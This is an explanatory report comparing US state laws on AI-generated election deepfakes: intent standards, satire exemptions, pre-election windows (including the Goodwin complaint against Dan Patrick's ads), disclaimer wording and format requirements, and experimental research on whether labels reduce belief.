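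Other states' standards fall between these. Hawaii's former law covered people who acted "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Recklessness means knowing about a risk and ignoring it. A version of South Dakota's bill published by the South Dakota Legislature combined an intent to injure a candidate with a standard close to Montana's, "knows or reasonably should know". California's older rule, AB 730, requires "actual malice", which in American speech law means knowing something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true.

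### Who made, paid for or posted it

Arizona's law can apply to anyone who both creates and distributes a deepfake, but not to someone who only reposts one. The Hobbs video reached more than 10,000 views after Wendy Rogers, a Republican state senator, reposted it. The video appeared long before the 90-day window, but even within the window, the law would not have covered Rogers just for reposting it. The law also excludes companies that provide the AI tools. It is less clear how the law applies when a committee hires a designer, since the designer uses the AI and the committee distributes the result.

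Montana's statute does not define "official election capacity." The phrase plainly fits campaign staff, parties and political committees. The rule probably doesn't cover a volunteer who makes a video at home and posts it for free, both because of that phrase and because it applies only to people who pay for or sponsor an ad.

California's AB 2355 applies only to committees, although an individual can qualify as one under state campaign finance law. A committee's social media post may also fall outside the law if the committee spends only staff time on it, because the state's disclosure rules for electronic ads exempt many such posts.

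A rule that applies only to committees can miss widely watched AI videos, as the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race showed. Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality television star, ran against the mayor, Karen Bass. One AI video showed Pratt as Batman and Bass as the Joker while Los Angeles burned. It had more than 5 million views on X by early June, according to Schneid. In another, which nearly 2 million people watched, four women confessed to each other after a pilates class that they were voting for Pratt.

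*LA mayor's race* (Haskell, 2026) reported in May that Pratt's supporters, not his campaign, made the videos. A filmmaker named Charlie Curran created many of them, and Pratt reposted them to his followers, including more than a million on X. Since AB 2355 applies to a committee that creates an ad or *originally* publishes or distributes it, a candidate can share a supporter's video with a huge audience without triggering the disclaimer. In the Miami Herald's *Batman, AI and the LA race*, Wendy Carrillo, the former legislator who wrote the law, called this a loophole that the state should close. Carrillo supported Bass, but her reading of the text seems sound.

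The answer could change if the campaign had secretly commissioned a video, because the campaign's committee might then count as the video's creator. Pratt said that outside supporters made many of the videos, and his campaign did not directly answer the newspaper's questions about coordination. Without evidence of an arrangement, the commission would have little basis to act.

In *Don't California My Arizona*, the lawyers Wilson and Woynerowski argue that fan-made videos are political commentary and that Arizona is right to target only fraudulent deepfakes. They say that AB 2355 didn't cover the Pratt videos because individuals made them, and that a court had already blocked AB 2839, which arguably would have covered them. They leave out AB 730, which applies to any person and was in effect when the videos spread, within 60 days of the June 2 primary. It probably didn't stop them because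 it exempts satire and requires material deception, and few people would believe that Bass was the Joker.

It is unclear whether AB 2355 would require a disclaimer on the Batman video if a committee had made it itself. The video shows an identifiable person doing something he never did, which is on the regulation's list, and the regulation's only exception for fanciful images is for an obvious animation or cartoon. But Silver told the hearing that an ad needs a disclaimer only if the ad as a whole would mislead a reasonable person about whether the media is authentic, so on his reading the video would not need one.

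### News outlets and platforms

Montana has the most detailed exemptions. A broadcaster, streaming service or website may show a deepfake in genuine news coverage if it makes clear that the content may be AI-made and inaccurate. Broadcasters are also exempt when a campaign pays them to run the ad, and when federal law requires them to carry a candidate's ads. A platform that sells advertising can protect itself by showing that its disclaimer rules match the state's and that it gave them to the ad buyer.

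Arizona's law has no news exemption but hardly needs one, because a newsroom that shows someone else's deepfake did not create it. The law does exempt online services as Section 230 defines them. AB 2355 doesn't change Section 230, and because it covers only committees, it doesn't normally apply to news outlets or platforms. Under all three laws, a candidate would therefore pursue whoever made or paid for the ad.

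### Why satire is the likeliest dispute

Arizona and Montana both exempt media that "constitutes satire or parody", but neither state's deepfake statute defines those words or gives judges a basis for choosing between the two obvious readings. If satire means something that no reasonable person would believe, Arizona's exemption is almost pointless, because the law already excludes such content. If satire also includes a realistic fake that mocks a candidate, anyone who deceives voters can claim afterward that it was a joke.

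Defendants have good reason to make this argument, as Dan Patrick's campaign did in Texas, and it fits much of the material from 2026. Jackson found that Michigan was getting over-the-top satire rather than the convincing fakes legislators had feared. One ad described by Hermani showed Perry Johnson, a 78-year-old Republican candidate for governor, dodging a rival's punches.

Ads that mix a realistic picture with a mocking message are hard to classify. One of Curran's videos showed a fake Bass talking about her accomplishments while walking past a homeless encampment. Matt Lesenyie, a political scientist, told the Miami Herald that it was "shot like a satire", but he did not say that this settled whether disclosure laws should apply. Karen North, a communication professor, said viewers generally recognize the Pratt videos as exaggerated. Her claim is easier to accept for a video showing Batman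 than for one showing a mayor on a city street, especially if a viewer sees only a few seconds.

Regulators have had the same difficulty. In Montana, complaints about mailers that added pride flags to real photographs of candidates stayed open for months before the state's regulator conceded that the mailers were protected satire, according to HLLI, the law firm for the committee behind them. A complaint in Colorado also raised the question of satire.

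Requiring satirists to label their work can create legal problems. AB 2839, California's blocked prohibition, exempted satire only if it carried a label, and Judge John Mendez found that the law both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). AB 2355 has no satire exemption, so a California committee must add the disclaimer if its satire looks real. Disputes under that law will be about whether a reasonable person would believe the ad.

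### One mailer under three laws

Suppose a committee wants to defeat a candidate for state senate. Three weeks before voting starts, it mails voters a realistic AI photograph of her at a party for payday lenders. The party never took place, the committee made the image itself, and the mailer has no disclaimer.

All three laws cover this mailer. Arizona's applies because the committee knew the scene was false, and the choice of scene is good evidence that it meant to hurt her and mislead voters. Montana's applies because the committee paid for the mailer and would struggle to deny that it was working in an official election capacity. California's is the simplest to apply because the image shows an identifiable person doing something she did not do, and nobody has to prove why the committee made it.

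The table shows what happens when one fact changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Arizona | Montana | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A private citizen makes the image and posts it online for free | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered, unless the citizen qualifies as a committee |
| The image is an obvious cartoon | Not covered | Unclear, but exempt if it is satire | Not covered |
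| The image flatters the candidate | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |

**A private citizen posts it.** Arizona's law still applies if she has the same knowledge and intent as the committee, but not if she only reposts an image that a stranger made. In Montana and California, she can probably post it without a disclaimer, even if it reaches more voters than the mailer would have.

**The image is cartoonish.** A drawing of the candidate dancing on a pile of coins isn't "realistic" enough to be covered by Arizona's law, and California's regulation doesn't require a disclaimer just because an image is an obvious cartoon. Montana's definition of AI-generated content doesn't require realism, so the committee should probably rely on the satire exemption there. A cartoon that makes a serious accusation without humor would be riskier.

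**The ad flatters the candidate.** Now the candidate's own committee mails a realistic AI photograph of her serving meals to flood victims, which she never did. Arizona's law doesn't apply, because nobody intends to injure her reputation, so the committee doesn't have to tell voters the photograph is fake. Montana's words "or otherwise deceive a voter" seem to cover the photograph, although a defense lawyer could argue that the law is aimed at attacks. In California the committee must add the disclaimer, just as her opponents had to.

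## Counting the days before an election

At least 12 of the 31 states apply their deepfake laws only during a set period before an election. An ad that runs before that period can be legal even if it meets every other condition of the law, so a campaign or a targeted candidate also has to check the date.

States have practical and constitutional reasons for such a limit. If a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe appears in March, she has months to prove that it is fake, but if it appears in the last week of October, she may have no time to reach the people who saw it. A law that applies for only a few weeks also restricts less political speech, which helps a state argue that it chose the least restrictive means.

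A pre-election window doesn't fix a law that is too broad in other ways. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticized a Texas bill that would have made it a crime to publish "artificially generated media" within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. FIRE argued that the bill did little to avoid the constitutional problems a court had already found in another Texas law on election speech.

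A drawback of the limit is that the same video can be lawful one day and a crime the next. Campaigns and outside groups start attacking well before October. PolitiFact reported that in the spring of 2026, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for US Senate in Texas. The state's window for the November election was still months away. A group that knows the dates can spread a fake all summer and stop the day the law begins to apply, after many voters have seen it.

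### Types of window

**90 days before an election.** Alabama and Michigan are two of the states with this window.

Texas has the shortest confirmed window, at **30 days**. The Texas Legislature's *Election Code* applies the state's ban to anyone who makes a deepfake video and has it published or distributed "within 30 days of an election". The words "an election" are broad, and in March KEYT applied the 30 days to the Republican primary runoff in late May as well as to the November election. It is unclear whether the window before the runoff would protect a candidate who wasn't on the runoff ballot.

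Texas legislators have repeatedly tried to extend or remove the 30-day limit. *S.B. No. 1044*, from 2023, would have started the period 90 days before an election. Two bills from 2025, *H.B. No. 401* and *H.B. No. 2795*, would have removed the limit. *H.B. No. 401* would have made no other change to the offense. Talarico, then a state representative, introduced *H.B. No. 2795* a year before he became a target of AI ads. Common Dreams reported that proposals to drop the 30-day rule had some bipartisan support but failed in the Republican-controlled legislature.

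Colorado's disclosure requirements apply for 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election, so they stop applying after the June primary and start again in August. The Colorado Attorney General's *Public Advisory Deep Fakes* (2024) told the public that the requirements would stay in effect until the general election concluded.

Under the Montana Legislature's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025), the state's 60-day window is counted back from "the initiation of voting", not from Election Day. Montana mails ballots weeks before Election Day, so the window is much longer than "60 days" suggests. MultiState describes it as 60 days for certain elections but omits that the count runs from the start of voting.

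The statute doesn't define the phrase, but Montana's campaign finance law uses it too, and the state's regulator has applied it. In 2016, he decided that the 60 days began on August 16, counting back from the start of absentee voting, according to State of Elections (2016), a William & Mary blog on election law. Sixty days after August 16 is October 15, so he seems to have used the mid-October date when absentee voting opened to voters generally. A court wouldn't have to read the deepfake law the same way, but his decision is the best guide available.

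**Conventions and absentee voting.** An amendment changed Minnesota's window effective August 1, 2024, according to State and Federal Communications' *Minnesota Bill Addressing Deep Fakes Passed Before Adjournment* (2024). The table of state laws above and the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) give the old window, which was the 90 days before any election.

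The current text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, covers the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting starts for a primary or general election. The convention rule makes sense because delegates can end a candidacy months before the public votes. Under the absentee rule, nobody can cast a ballot in a state or local election before the ban applies. But the section does not state when the absentee period ends. If it ends with each election, a deepfake posted between the August primary and the start of absentee voting for November could be legal.

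Maryland's law applies all year, and official summaries of the laws in Washington, Wisconsin and several other states list no pre-election window. At the end of September 2026, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, sent her opponent a cease-and-desist letter about an AI video from August, according to Walker. With no window, the video's August date would not by itself defeat a claim under the state's deepfake law.

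### The calendar for November 3, 2026

The table shows the windows in days before Election Day, alongside two voting schedules. One is from Yellowstone County's *August 2026 Commissioner Update* (2026), which covers Billings, Montana. The other is from Texas, where in-person early voting opened on October 19.

| Date in 2026 | Days before Election Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | 106 | Montana's window opens, if voting starts with military and overseas ballots |
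| August 5 | 90 | 90-day windows open, including Colorado's for a general election |
| August 10 | 85 | Montana's window opens, if voting starts with the general mailing of ballots |
| September 4 | 60 | 60-day windows counted from Election Day open, including that of California's AB 730 |
| September 18 | 46 | Yellowstone County mails military and overseas ballots |
| September 19 | 45 | Texas's window opens, if the 30 days run back from in-person early voting |
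| October 4 | 30 | Texas's window opens, if the 30 days run back from Election Day |
| October 9 | 25 | Yellowstone County mails ballots to voters generally |
| October 19 | 15 | In-person early voting opens in Texas |
| November 3 | 0 | Election Day |

A single day can matter because states differ in how they count the first and last days of a legal period. One complaint in Colorado came on the 90th day itself. A careful campaign would add a day or two to each end of the period.

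A short window can leave out voters who receive their ballots early. If Montana had a 30-day window counted from Election Day, it would have opened on October 4. Yellowstone County mailed its military and overseas ballots 16 days before that, so a soldier from Billings could have seen an election deepfake, filled in her ballot and mailed it back before the law applied. Most other voters in the county would have been only slightly better protected, because their ballots went out five days after the window opened.

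In Texas, the gap is narrower than the argument about early voting suggests. Even counted from Election Day, the ban takes effect on October 4, 15 days before early in-person voting begins. Only people voting by mail might vote before then.

Longer windows mostly avoid this problem. A 60-day window counted from Election Day would open two weeks before Yellowstone County's first ballots went out, and a 90-day window more than six weeks before. Montana's rule does about as well as a 90-day window if the count starts from the general mailing. It also moves with the voting schedule, so if the legislature moves voting earlier, it doesn't have to amend the deepfake law. But a campaign can't work out when the window opens until it knows which ballots count as the start of voting, and the two readings give dates three weeks apart.

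### Vikki Goodwin's complaint against Dan Patrick

The most prominent dispute in 2026 over a pre-election window came from Texas. On September 5, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick posted a 50-second ad on X to mark the start of the college football season, as Priest reported in *Texas college football brands used in Dan Patrick’s AI campaign ad* (2026). The ad showed AI-generated versions of three Democrats at university games. The fake Goodwin proposed a brisket tax and a "nostalgia surcharge", according to the San Antonio Current. The fake Talarico ate tofu, and a fake Gina Hinojosa, the party's candidate for governor, demanded permits for the finger-gun gesture that Texas Tech fans make.

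Texas has had an election deepfake ban since 2019, so the San Antonio Current was wrong to say that no laws regulate AI in political ads. But the claim was close to true in practice in early September, because the ban applies only during a set period before Election Day, and that period was still weeks away.

At that stage, trademarks looked like a more promising way to get the ad removed, since a university's rules on using its name and symbols apply all year. State representative Terry Canales, a Democrat, asked the presidents of the three universities whose brands appeared in the ad whether they had authorized it. His chief of staff told Priest that Canales wanted them to seek its removal if they had not. Texas A&M promised to look into it, but the other two had not replied by September 11. Andrew Cates, a Texas election lawyer, doubted that the universities would act, because they had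 a lot to lose. Patrick presides over the state senate, which has a lot of influence over their funding.

On Saturday, September 19, Goodwin filed a complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office about two ads containing AI-generated videos of her, Leggio reported in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (2026). In an affidavit, she stated that she had not done or said the things shown, and that Patrick had posted the video to deceive Texans, injure a candidate or influence the election. To bring the ads within the 30 days, she pointed out that in-person early voting would begin on October 19 and that mail ballots were about to go out. September 19 was exactly 30 days before early voting, so by her count she filed on the first day of the window.

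Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, called the material "an obvious parody produced to entertain" and said the campaign had not published or distributed any of it within 30 days of the election. The posts were still public when Goodwin filed. Her communications director said they were gone the next day and that the removal seemed like an admission of guilt.

The campaign could equally have removed the ads out of caution. It would have had good reason to take them down by October 4 anyway, and it lost little by doing so two weeks early, because they had already been online for days and drawn national coverage.

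Patrick's campaign has the stronger case about timing, based on the statute's wording. In ordinary use, "30 days of an election" means 30 days from Election Day, and judges tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in favor of the accused. The failed bills also weakly support this reading, since legislators who wanted a longer period thought they had to amend the law to get one.

Patrick posted the football ad 44 days before early voting began, which was two weeks before the 30-day window opened even by Goodwin's count. The other ad was already online when she filed, so it also went up too early unless the campaign posted it that day. To win on timing, she would have to show both that the 30 days run back from early voting and that leaving a video online counts as publishing or distributing it.

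The mailing of ballots would have given her a better date to count from. If the "election" begins when officials send out the first ballots, and they did so by October 5, then September 5 falls within the 30 days and she doesn't need to rely on the ad staying online. But the statute doesn't mention ballots, and a court would have to read its words more loosely to accept this date than to accept October 19.

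Texas's deepfake provision contains no satire exemption, but it defines a deepfake video as one "created with the intent to deceive". If Patrick's campaign made the ad as a joke that it expected everyone to recognize, a prosecutor couldn't prove that part of the offense. The brisket tax supports the campaign's claim that the ad was parody, though the realistic picture of Goodwin supports her claim that it was deceptive. A prosecutor would need evidence of what the ad's makers meant viewers to believe.

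No charge had been reported by early December, so no court has decided when the Texas window opens. The complaint may still have helped get the videos taken down six weeks before Election Day, though the football ad had already been online for about two weeks.

### Ads posted before the window opens

Each airing of a television ad inside the window is a new act, but a campaign uploads a post to X only once, and people may keep watching it for months. The verb that legislators chose largely determines whether the law covers a post that was legal when it went up.

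Colorado's law has the best wording for a targeted candidate. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) listed "display" as a forbidden act, along with distributing, publishing and broadcasting, and the Colorado Secretary of State repeats the word in guidance on the law. If a campaign posts an unlabeled deepfake on its page in June and leaves it up, it is arguably still displaying the video on August 5.

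The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) began with the same list, but legislators replaced "distribute, disseminate, publish, broadcast, transmit, or display" with "pay for or sponsor the production, creation, or distribution". A committee that paid for a video in the spring and then left it on its website has probably not broken the law. If it keeps paying a platform to promote the video after the window opens, it is paying for distribution and needs the disclaimer.

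In Texas, the question is whether someone who leaves a video up "causes" it to be distributed in the 30 days before the election. Goodwin's side could argue that X distributes the video again each time someone views it, and that Patrick could have stopped this at any time by deleting the post.

A nearby section of the same chapter weakens that argument. It requires political ads to name who paid for them, and it forbids people to "continue to use" a published ad that they know lacks this information. It also has special rules for signs and printed material already in circulation. The legislature therefore knew how to cover old ads that stay in use. It amended that section in 2019, the same year it wrote the deepfake ban, but did not put "continue to use" in the ban.

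Minnesota's statute could support either side. A violation requires that someone "disseminates" a deepfake, or agrees to, and that the dissemination takes place inside the window. That sounds like a single act, but the statute also allows lawsuits against a person who is "in the course of violating" it, which suggests that a violation can continue over time. It also allows a suit against someone reasonably believed to be about to violate it, so a candidate who learns that an opponent plans to repost an old deepfake can sue before the window opens.

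Because the statutes use different verbs, a candidate who finds an old deepfake should save dated proof that it was still online after the pre-election window opened, and find out whether anyone was still paying to promote it. Proof that it was online may be enough in Colorado, but in Montana she would probably need to show that someone was still paying to promote it.

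## Writing a disclaimer that complies, and what it does to viewers

The required disclaimer differs from state to state. Arizona accepts any clear statement that the ad contains AI-generated content. Colorado requires a particular sentence, in letters at least as large as any others in the ad, and a record stored in the file.

### A duty or a defense

Some states require the disclaimer. Under the Florida Legislature's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2024), a political ad needs one if it uses AI to show a real person doing something that never happened and its maker meant to injure a candidate. Anyone who pays for such an ad and omits the disclaimer commits a misdemeanor. California's AB 2355 and Utah's law also require disclaimers. In these states, omitting the disclaimer is the violation, so an official who has seen the ad already has part of the evidence.

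In other states the disclaimer is a defense. The Washington State Legislature's *Action by candidate for relief and damages* lets a candidate sue over a manipulated image or recording of her, but protects the sponsor if the ad carried the disclaimer. It doesn't require sponsors to add one. The candidate has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that the ad used synthetic media. The sponsor then has to show that the disclaimer appeared in the right size and for the right length of time, and should therefore keep a copy of the ad exactly as it ran.

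Michigan has both forms, in two statutes that call for different disclaimers. The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires a disclaimer on paid ads that AI generated "in whole or substantially". In a video with sound, the disclaimer must appear for at least four seconds, and someone must read it aloud for at least three seconds. The fine for a first violation is at most $250.

The *Michigan Election Law* bans deceptive AI media in the 90 days before an election unless a disclaimer stays on screen for the entire video. A campaign that shows its disclaimer for four seconds and reads it aloud can satisfy the first statute and still risk 90 days in jail under Michigan's.

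Aric Nesbitt's tractor ad used wording from both laws. In Bridge Michigan's transcript, the AI version of the attorney general says that AI generated the whole video, as the Campaign Finance Act requires. She then uses wording from the Election Law, saying that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows things that did not occur. The Election Law also requires those words to stay on screen in a video, so reading them aloud at the end is not enough. Nesbitt probably didn't need the disclaimer as a defense, since few viewers would have believed that he drove a tractor at the governor.

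### What the statutes specify

The table compares five states' rules for video and audio ads. The California column gives the rules for outside groups, meaning committees that neither a party nor a candidate controls.

| | Arizona | California (AB 2355) | Colorado | Florida | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must mention AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
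| Text size in a video | Not specified | Capitals 4% of the screen's height or width, whichever is less | At least as large as the largest other text | At least 4% of the picture's height | At least as large as the largest other text |
| Time on screen | Not specified | 5 seconds in an ad of up to 30 seconds, 10 in a longer one | Not specified | Whole video | Whole video |
| Spoken disclaimer | Not specified | Radio and telephone ads, at the start or end | Audio ads, at the start and end | Any ad with sound, at the start or end | Audio-only ads, at the start and end |
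| Data in the file | None | None | Disclaimer, AI tool, date and time | None | None |

#### Wording

California's disclaimer is "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Florida's is "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)." Washington's disclaimer for videos is "This video has been manipulated."

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024) requires a longer statement. It tells viewers that someone edited the video and that what a person seems to say or do in it "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The statement doesn't mention AI, although the law applies only to AI-generated content. The Arizona Legislature's text sets no exact wording, but it requires the disclaimer to convey to a reasonable person that the ad "includes content generated by artificial intelligence".

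California's and Florida's disclaimers describe how the ad was made, so a viewer who reads "in whole or in part" can't tell whether AI invented the candidate's words or only the background. Colorado's disclaimer states that the scene itself is false, which is more useful to a voter who wants to know whether the candidate really said it.

Michigan's defense also requires a warning that the speech or conduct did not occur. The statute's model sentence is "sufficient, but not necessary", so a campaign can use its own words if they convey the same facts. One sentence can serve in both Michigan and Alabama, because Alabama also requires a disclaimer to say that the media was manipulated by technical means and that the events did not happen, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute.

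The Utah Legislature's *Disclosure of synthetic media* (2024) bases the disclaimer's wording on which parts of a video are synthetic. The text is "This video content generated by AI" if only the pictures are synthetic, and "This content generated by AI" if the sound is too.

Colorado's statute fixes the disclaimer's wording, but a disclaimer that substantially complies may be enough under the Colorado Code of Regulations' *Complaints filed under section 1-45-111.7, C.R.S* (2024). This could protect a campaign that left out a word, but it would be a poor reason to use different wording on purpose.

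#### Size and position

Colorado and Washington base the disclaimer's required size on the largest other text in the ad. This stops a sponsor from printing a huge accusation above a tiny disclaimer, but a large headline then forces the sponsor to give up much of the picture to the disclaimer. A federal judge objected to a similar size rule in California's blocked prohibition, AB 2839. Michigan bases the required size on the majority of the other text, so one big headline doesn't change it.

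California's AB 2355 sets different disclaimer formats for outside groups and candidates. An outside group must put its disclaimers on a solid black background across the bottom third of the screen, or the bottom quarter if it has no major donors to list. The AI disclaimer goes at the top of that area, in white Arial type. A candidate's own television ad needs no black background, and the text needs to appear for only four seconds. Voters are therefore more likely to notice the disclaimer on an outside group's ad than on a candidate's.

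The format rule for candidates' own social media ads covers only the notice of who paid. AB 2355's general duty still applies to those ads, so candidates must make the AI disclaimer "clear and conspicuous" with little guidance on how.

#### Time, speech and language

Michigan's Election Law and the Florida and Washington statutes require the disclaimer for the whole video. Utah requires it during each portion that contains synthetic media. California's rule is more lenient, but an outside group's online video longer than 30 seconds must carry the disclaimer at the beginning, where viewers who stop early will still see it. Colorado's statute sets no minimum time, so leaving the text up throughout is safest.

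Most of these states require a spoken disclaimer in radio ads. In a recording longer than two minutes, the disclaimer must be repeated at least every minute in Colorado and at least every two minutes in Washington. An earlier Senate version of the Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1359* (2024) had a rule much like Washington's, but the final law left it out, so an Arizona radio ad has to meet only the general standard of clear and conspicuous disclosure.

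Michigan requires the disclaimer to be in the same language as the ad. Florida's AI provision and California's AB 2355 prescribe an English sentence and set no separate rule for ads in other languages. A campaign that runs a Spanish ad in either state could print the English sentence to satisfy the text of the law and add a Spanish translation to inform the audience.

#### Data in the file

Colorado requires a deepfake ad's metadata, which is information stored in the file but not shown on screen, to contain the disclaimer, the identity of the AI tool, and the date and time of creation. The disclaimer must also be hard for later users to remove, both on screen and in the metadata, as far as technology allows. The statute refers to a single "tool", but a producer may use one program for the face and another for the voice, so a careful campaign would list both.

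Utah goes further for online ads by requiring the file to carry a record of who created the content, who changed it later, and whether anyone used generative AI to create or change it. The record must be tamper-evident, meaning that any later change to it leaves a trace.

*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* lists Washington and Colorado as states that require labels in metadata, but the text of Washington's statute that took effect in January 2026 contains no such requirement. A campaign could include the metadata anyway at little cost, but should not expect it to replace the on-screen disclaimer.

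Metadata mainly helps a reporter or investigator who obtains the original file. Many platforms remove it when someone uploads a video, and a screen recording creates a new file without it. *H.B. 276*, which the Utah Legislature passed in 2026, would address part of this problem by requiring large online platforms to detect, disclose and preserve such data.

### One 30-second ad in four states

Suppose an outside group with several large donors wants to influence the 2026 elections for governor in Arizona, California, Colorado and Florida. It produces one 30-second video and changes only the candidate's face, voice and name for each state. Every version shows a realistic AI-generated candidate signing an order closing rural hospitals and laughing about it. The group knows that none of the candidates did this. The ad runs in October, inside every pre-election window, so it needs a disclaimer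 in all four states.

The group wants to write one disclaimer and use it everywhere. The table shows what happens if it uses one state's wording and gets the size and timing right.

| Sentence used | Arizona | California | Colorado | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's | Probably complies | Complies | Fails | Fails |
| Colorado's | Fails | Fails | Complies | Fails |
| Florida's | Complies | Fails | Fails | Complies |

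No single sentence works in all four states, because California, Colorado and Florida each set their own wording. Colorado's sentence fails even in Arizona, the most flexible state, because a viewer could think an ordinary video editor had altered the footage. California's sentence probably works in Arizona, though "generated or substantially altered" leaves open whether AI generated anything. The group could argue in Colorado that California's sentence substantially complies, but that argument looks weak because the sentence doesn't warn viewers that the conduct shown is false.

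The group could instead put all three sentences on screen. They come to 40 words, on top of the notice of who paid for the ad, which Colorado's regulations and Florida's statute treat as a separate requirement. The video would then need:

- all three sentences on screen for the full 30 seconds, to satisfy Florida and to be safe in Colorado;
- California's black area for at least five seconds, with California's sentence at the top and the other two outside it, since the state restricts what else may appear there;
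- Florida's sentence read aloud at the start or end, which takes about five or six seconds at an ordinary speaking pace;
- metadata with Colorado's disclaimer, the AI tools, and the date and time of creation.

Colorado's size rule causes the most trouble. The state's required disclaimer has about 106 characters. If the ad's main accusation is in letters 8% of the height of a widescreen picture, and letters are on average half as wide as they are tall, a disclaimer of the same size fills three lines and about a quarter of the screen. Limiting all the ad's text to 4% of the picture's height reduces the disclaimer to two lines and less than a tenth of the screen, but makes the accusation much less striking.

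Colorado requires a spoken disclaimer at the start and end of an "audio communication", but the statute doesn't specify whether a video with a soundtrack counts. Reading the disclaimer aloud twice would take about 14 seconds, almost half the ad. The statute treats visual and audio communications separately, so a video probably needs only the written disclaimer, but a cautious group would ask the Colorado secretary of state before buying airtime.

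The combined version might technically satisfy all four states, but so much text could make it hard to argue that any one disclaimer is clear and conspicuous. The group would do better to make three designs: one for California, one for Colorado, and one for Florida and Arizona that uses Florida's sentence. The group is already changing the candidate's face for each state, so changing the disclaimer adds little work.

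Adding Washington would require a fourth design. Colorado's sentence describes the video as "edited", while Washington's statute calls for "manipulated".

### Common faults

A Colorado video shows how several faults can occur together. In summer 2026, the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, posted a 45-second AI video about a tax measure that state senator Cathy Kipp had sponsored. It showed Kipp as a grocery clerk refusing to give a customer change. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law* reported that a small disclaimer reading "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" appeared for about three seconds.

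A hearing officer dismissed Kipp's complaint in November because the video was parody and satire, according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). A campaign that can't rely on the satire exemption should not copy that disclaimer.

The institute's video showed its message about the tax in large letters and the disclaimer in small ones. Colorado requires the disclaimer to be at least as large as the largest other text. Designers often add legal text last, when little space remains, but in Colorado and Washington they need to size the headline and disclaimer together.

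A three-second disclaimer would be too short in Florida and Washington, which require it throughout the ad. In California, an outside group would have to show it for ten seconds in a 45-second ad, and at the beginning if the ad ran online. A lawful five-second disclaimer at the end of a shorter ad still won't be seen by viewers who have already scrolled past.

A joking disclaimer doesn't comply where the statute specifies the sentence. Arizona might accept the cashier line if it were large enough, because it does disclose that AI generated the content. Nesbitt's ad used humor more safely, by making the speaker the joke and having her use the legal wording.

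Reposting an ad can remove its disclaimer. Someone who reposts only the first ten seconds removes a disclaimer at the end, and cropping the picture can remove one at the bottom. Text that stays on screen near the fake face is more likely to survive. A caption typed above a post is the weakest choice, since it disappears when someone downloads the video and uploads it again.

Some lawful disclaimers don't appear on the ad itself. California's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC, explains in *Political Advertising Disclosures* (2025) that a committee can put the disclaimer for certain image posts on its profile's header photo. A follower who sees such a post in her feed may never visit the profile. For very small banner ads, the AI disclaimer can be on a linked website instead. These exceptions make sense for images too small to fit text, but they also allow a realistic deepfake to reach voters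 with no visible warning.

Campaigns sometimes have to judge whether an edit needs a disclaimer. They can use AI to slightly change a candidate's smile without triggering AB 2355, but Norton warned in *Regulation 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* that making her look enraged, terrified or severely distressed could require one. The amount of editing may be similar, but the second edit gives voters a false idea of how she behaved.

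A platform's own AI label probably won't satisfy a state that specifies the wording of its disclaimer, and neither will a notice of who paid for the ad. The Washington Administrative Code's *Synthetic media* (2024) says that the synthetic media disclosure is required in addition to the state's other disclosures and cannot replace them.

If a campaign makes a deepfake by editing real footage, the defense in Michigan's Election Law applies only if the ad also cites the source of the original. For example, an ad that changes a candidate's answer in a debate would have to direct viewers to the unedited debate. The citation is probably the most useful information in any of these disclaimers, because a doubtful viewer can use it to check the claim.

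### Do disclaimers inform viewers?

Legislators assume that a voter who reads the disclaimer will give the deepfake less weight. In experiments, people do become more skeptical, but a fake can still affect their judgment after they learn that it is fake.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two survey experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans for *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025). Participants saw misleading AI-generated images in social media posts, with or without a label. Some labels explained how the image was made, as California's and Florida's disclaimers do. Others warned that the content could mislead, which is closer to Colorado's approach. All the labels significantly reduced belief in the posts' claims. But labels that only disclosed the use of AI tended to have little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

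This is the best evidence that disclaimers do some good, because the sample was large and the researchers measured belief in the false claim. It also suggests that states should not expect the words "artificial intelligence" alone to do much to slow a deepfake's spread. However, the experiments used still images, and a video of a candidate speaking may be harder to dismiss.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or another wrong. Some participants were warned beforehand that the video was fake. The confession still influenced their judgments of the person's guilt, and disbelief in the warning could not fully explain the result.

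The hypothetical bribe confession that Louisiana would allow with a warning could hurt the depicted candidate even among voters who read and believe the warning. State disclaimers may also work less well than the ones in the experiment, because participants received theirs before the video, while a voter may see only a line of text at the bottom of the screen or no disclaimer until the last five seconds.

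The people in those videos were not well-known politicians, though. Most voters already have an opinion of a sitting governor and may reject a confession that doesn't fit it. A little-known candidate for the state legislature is more like the people in the videos, and she also has less money to respond to a deepfake ad.

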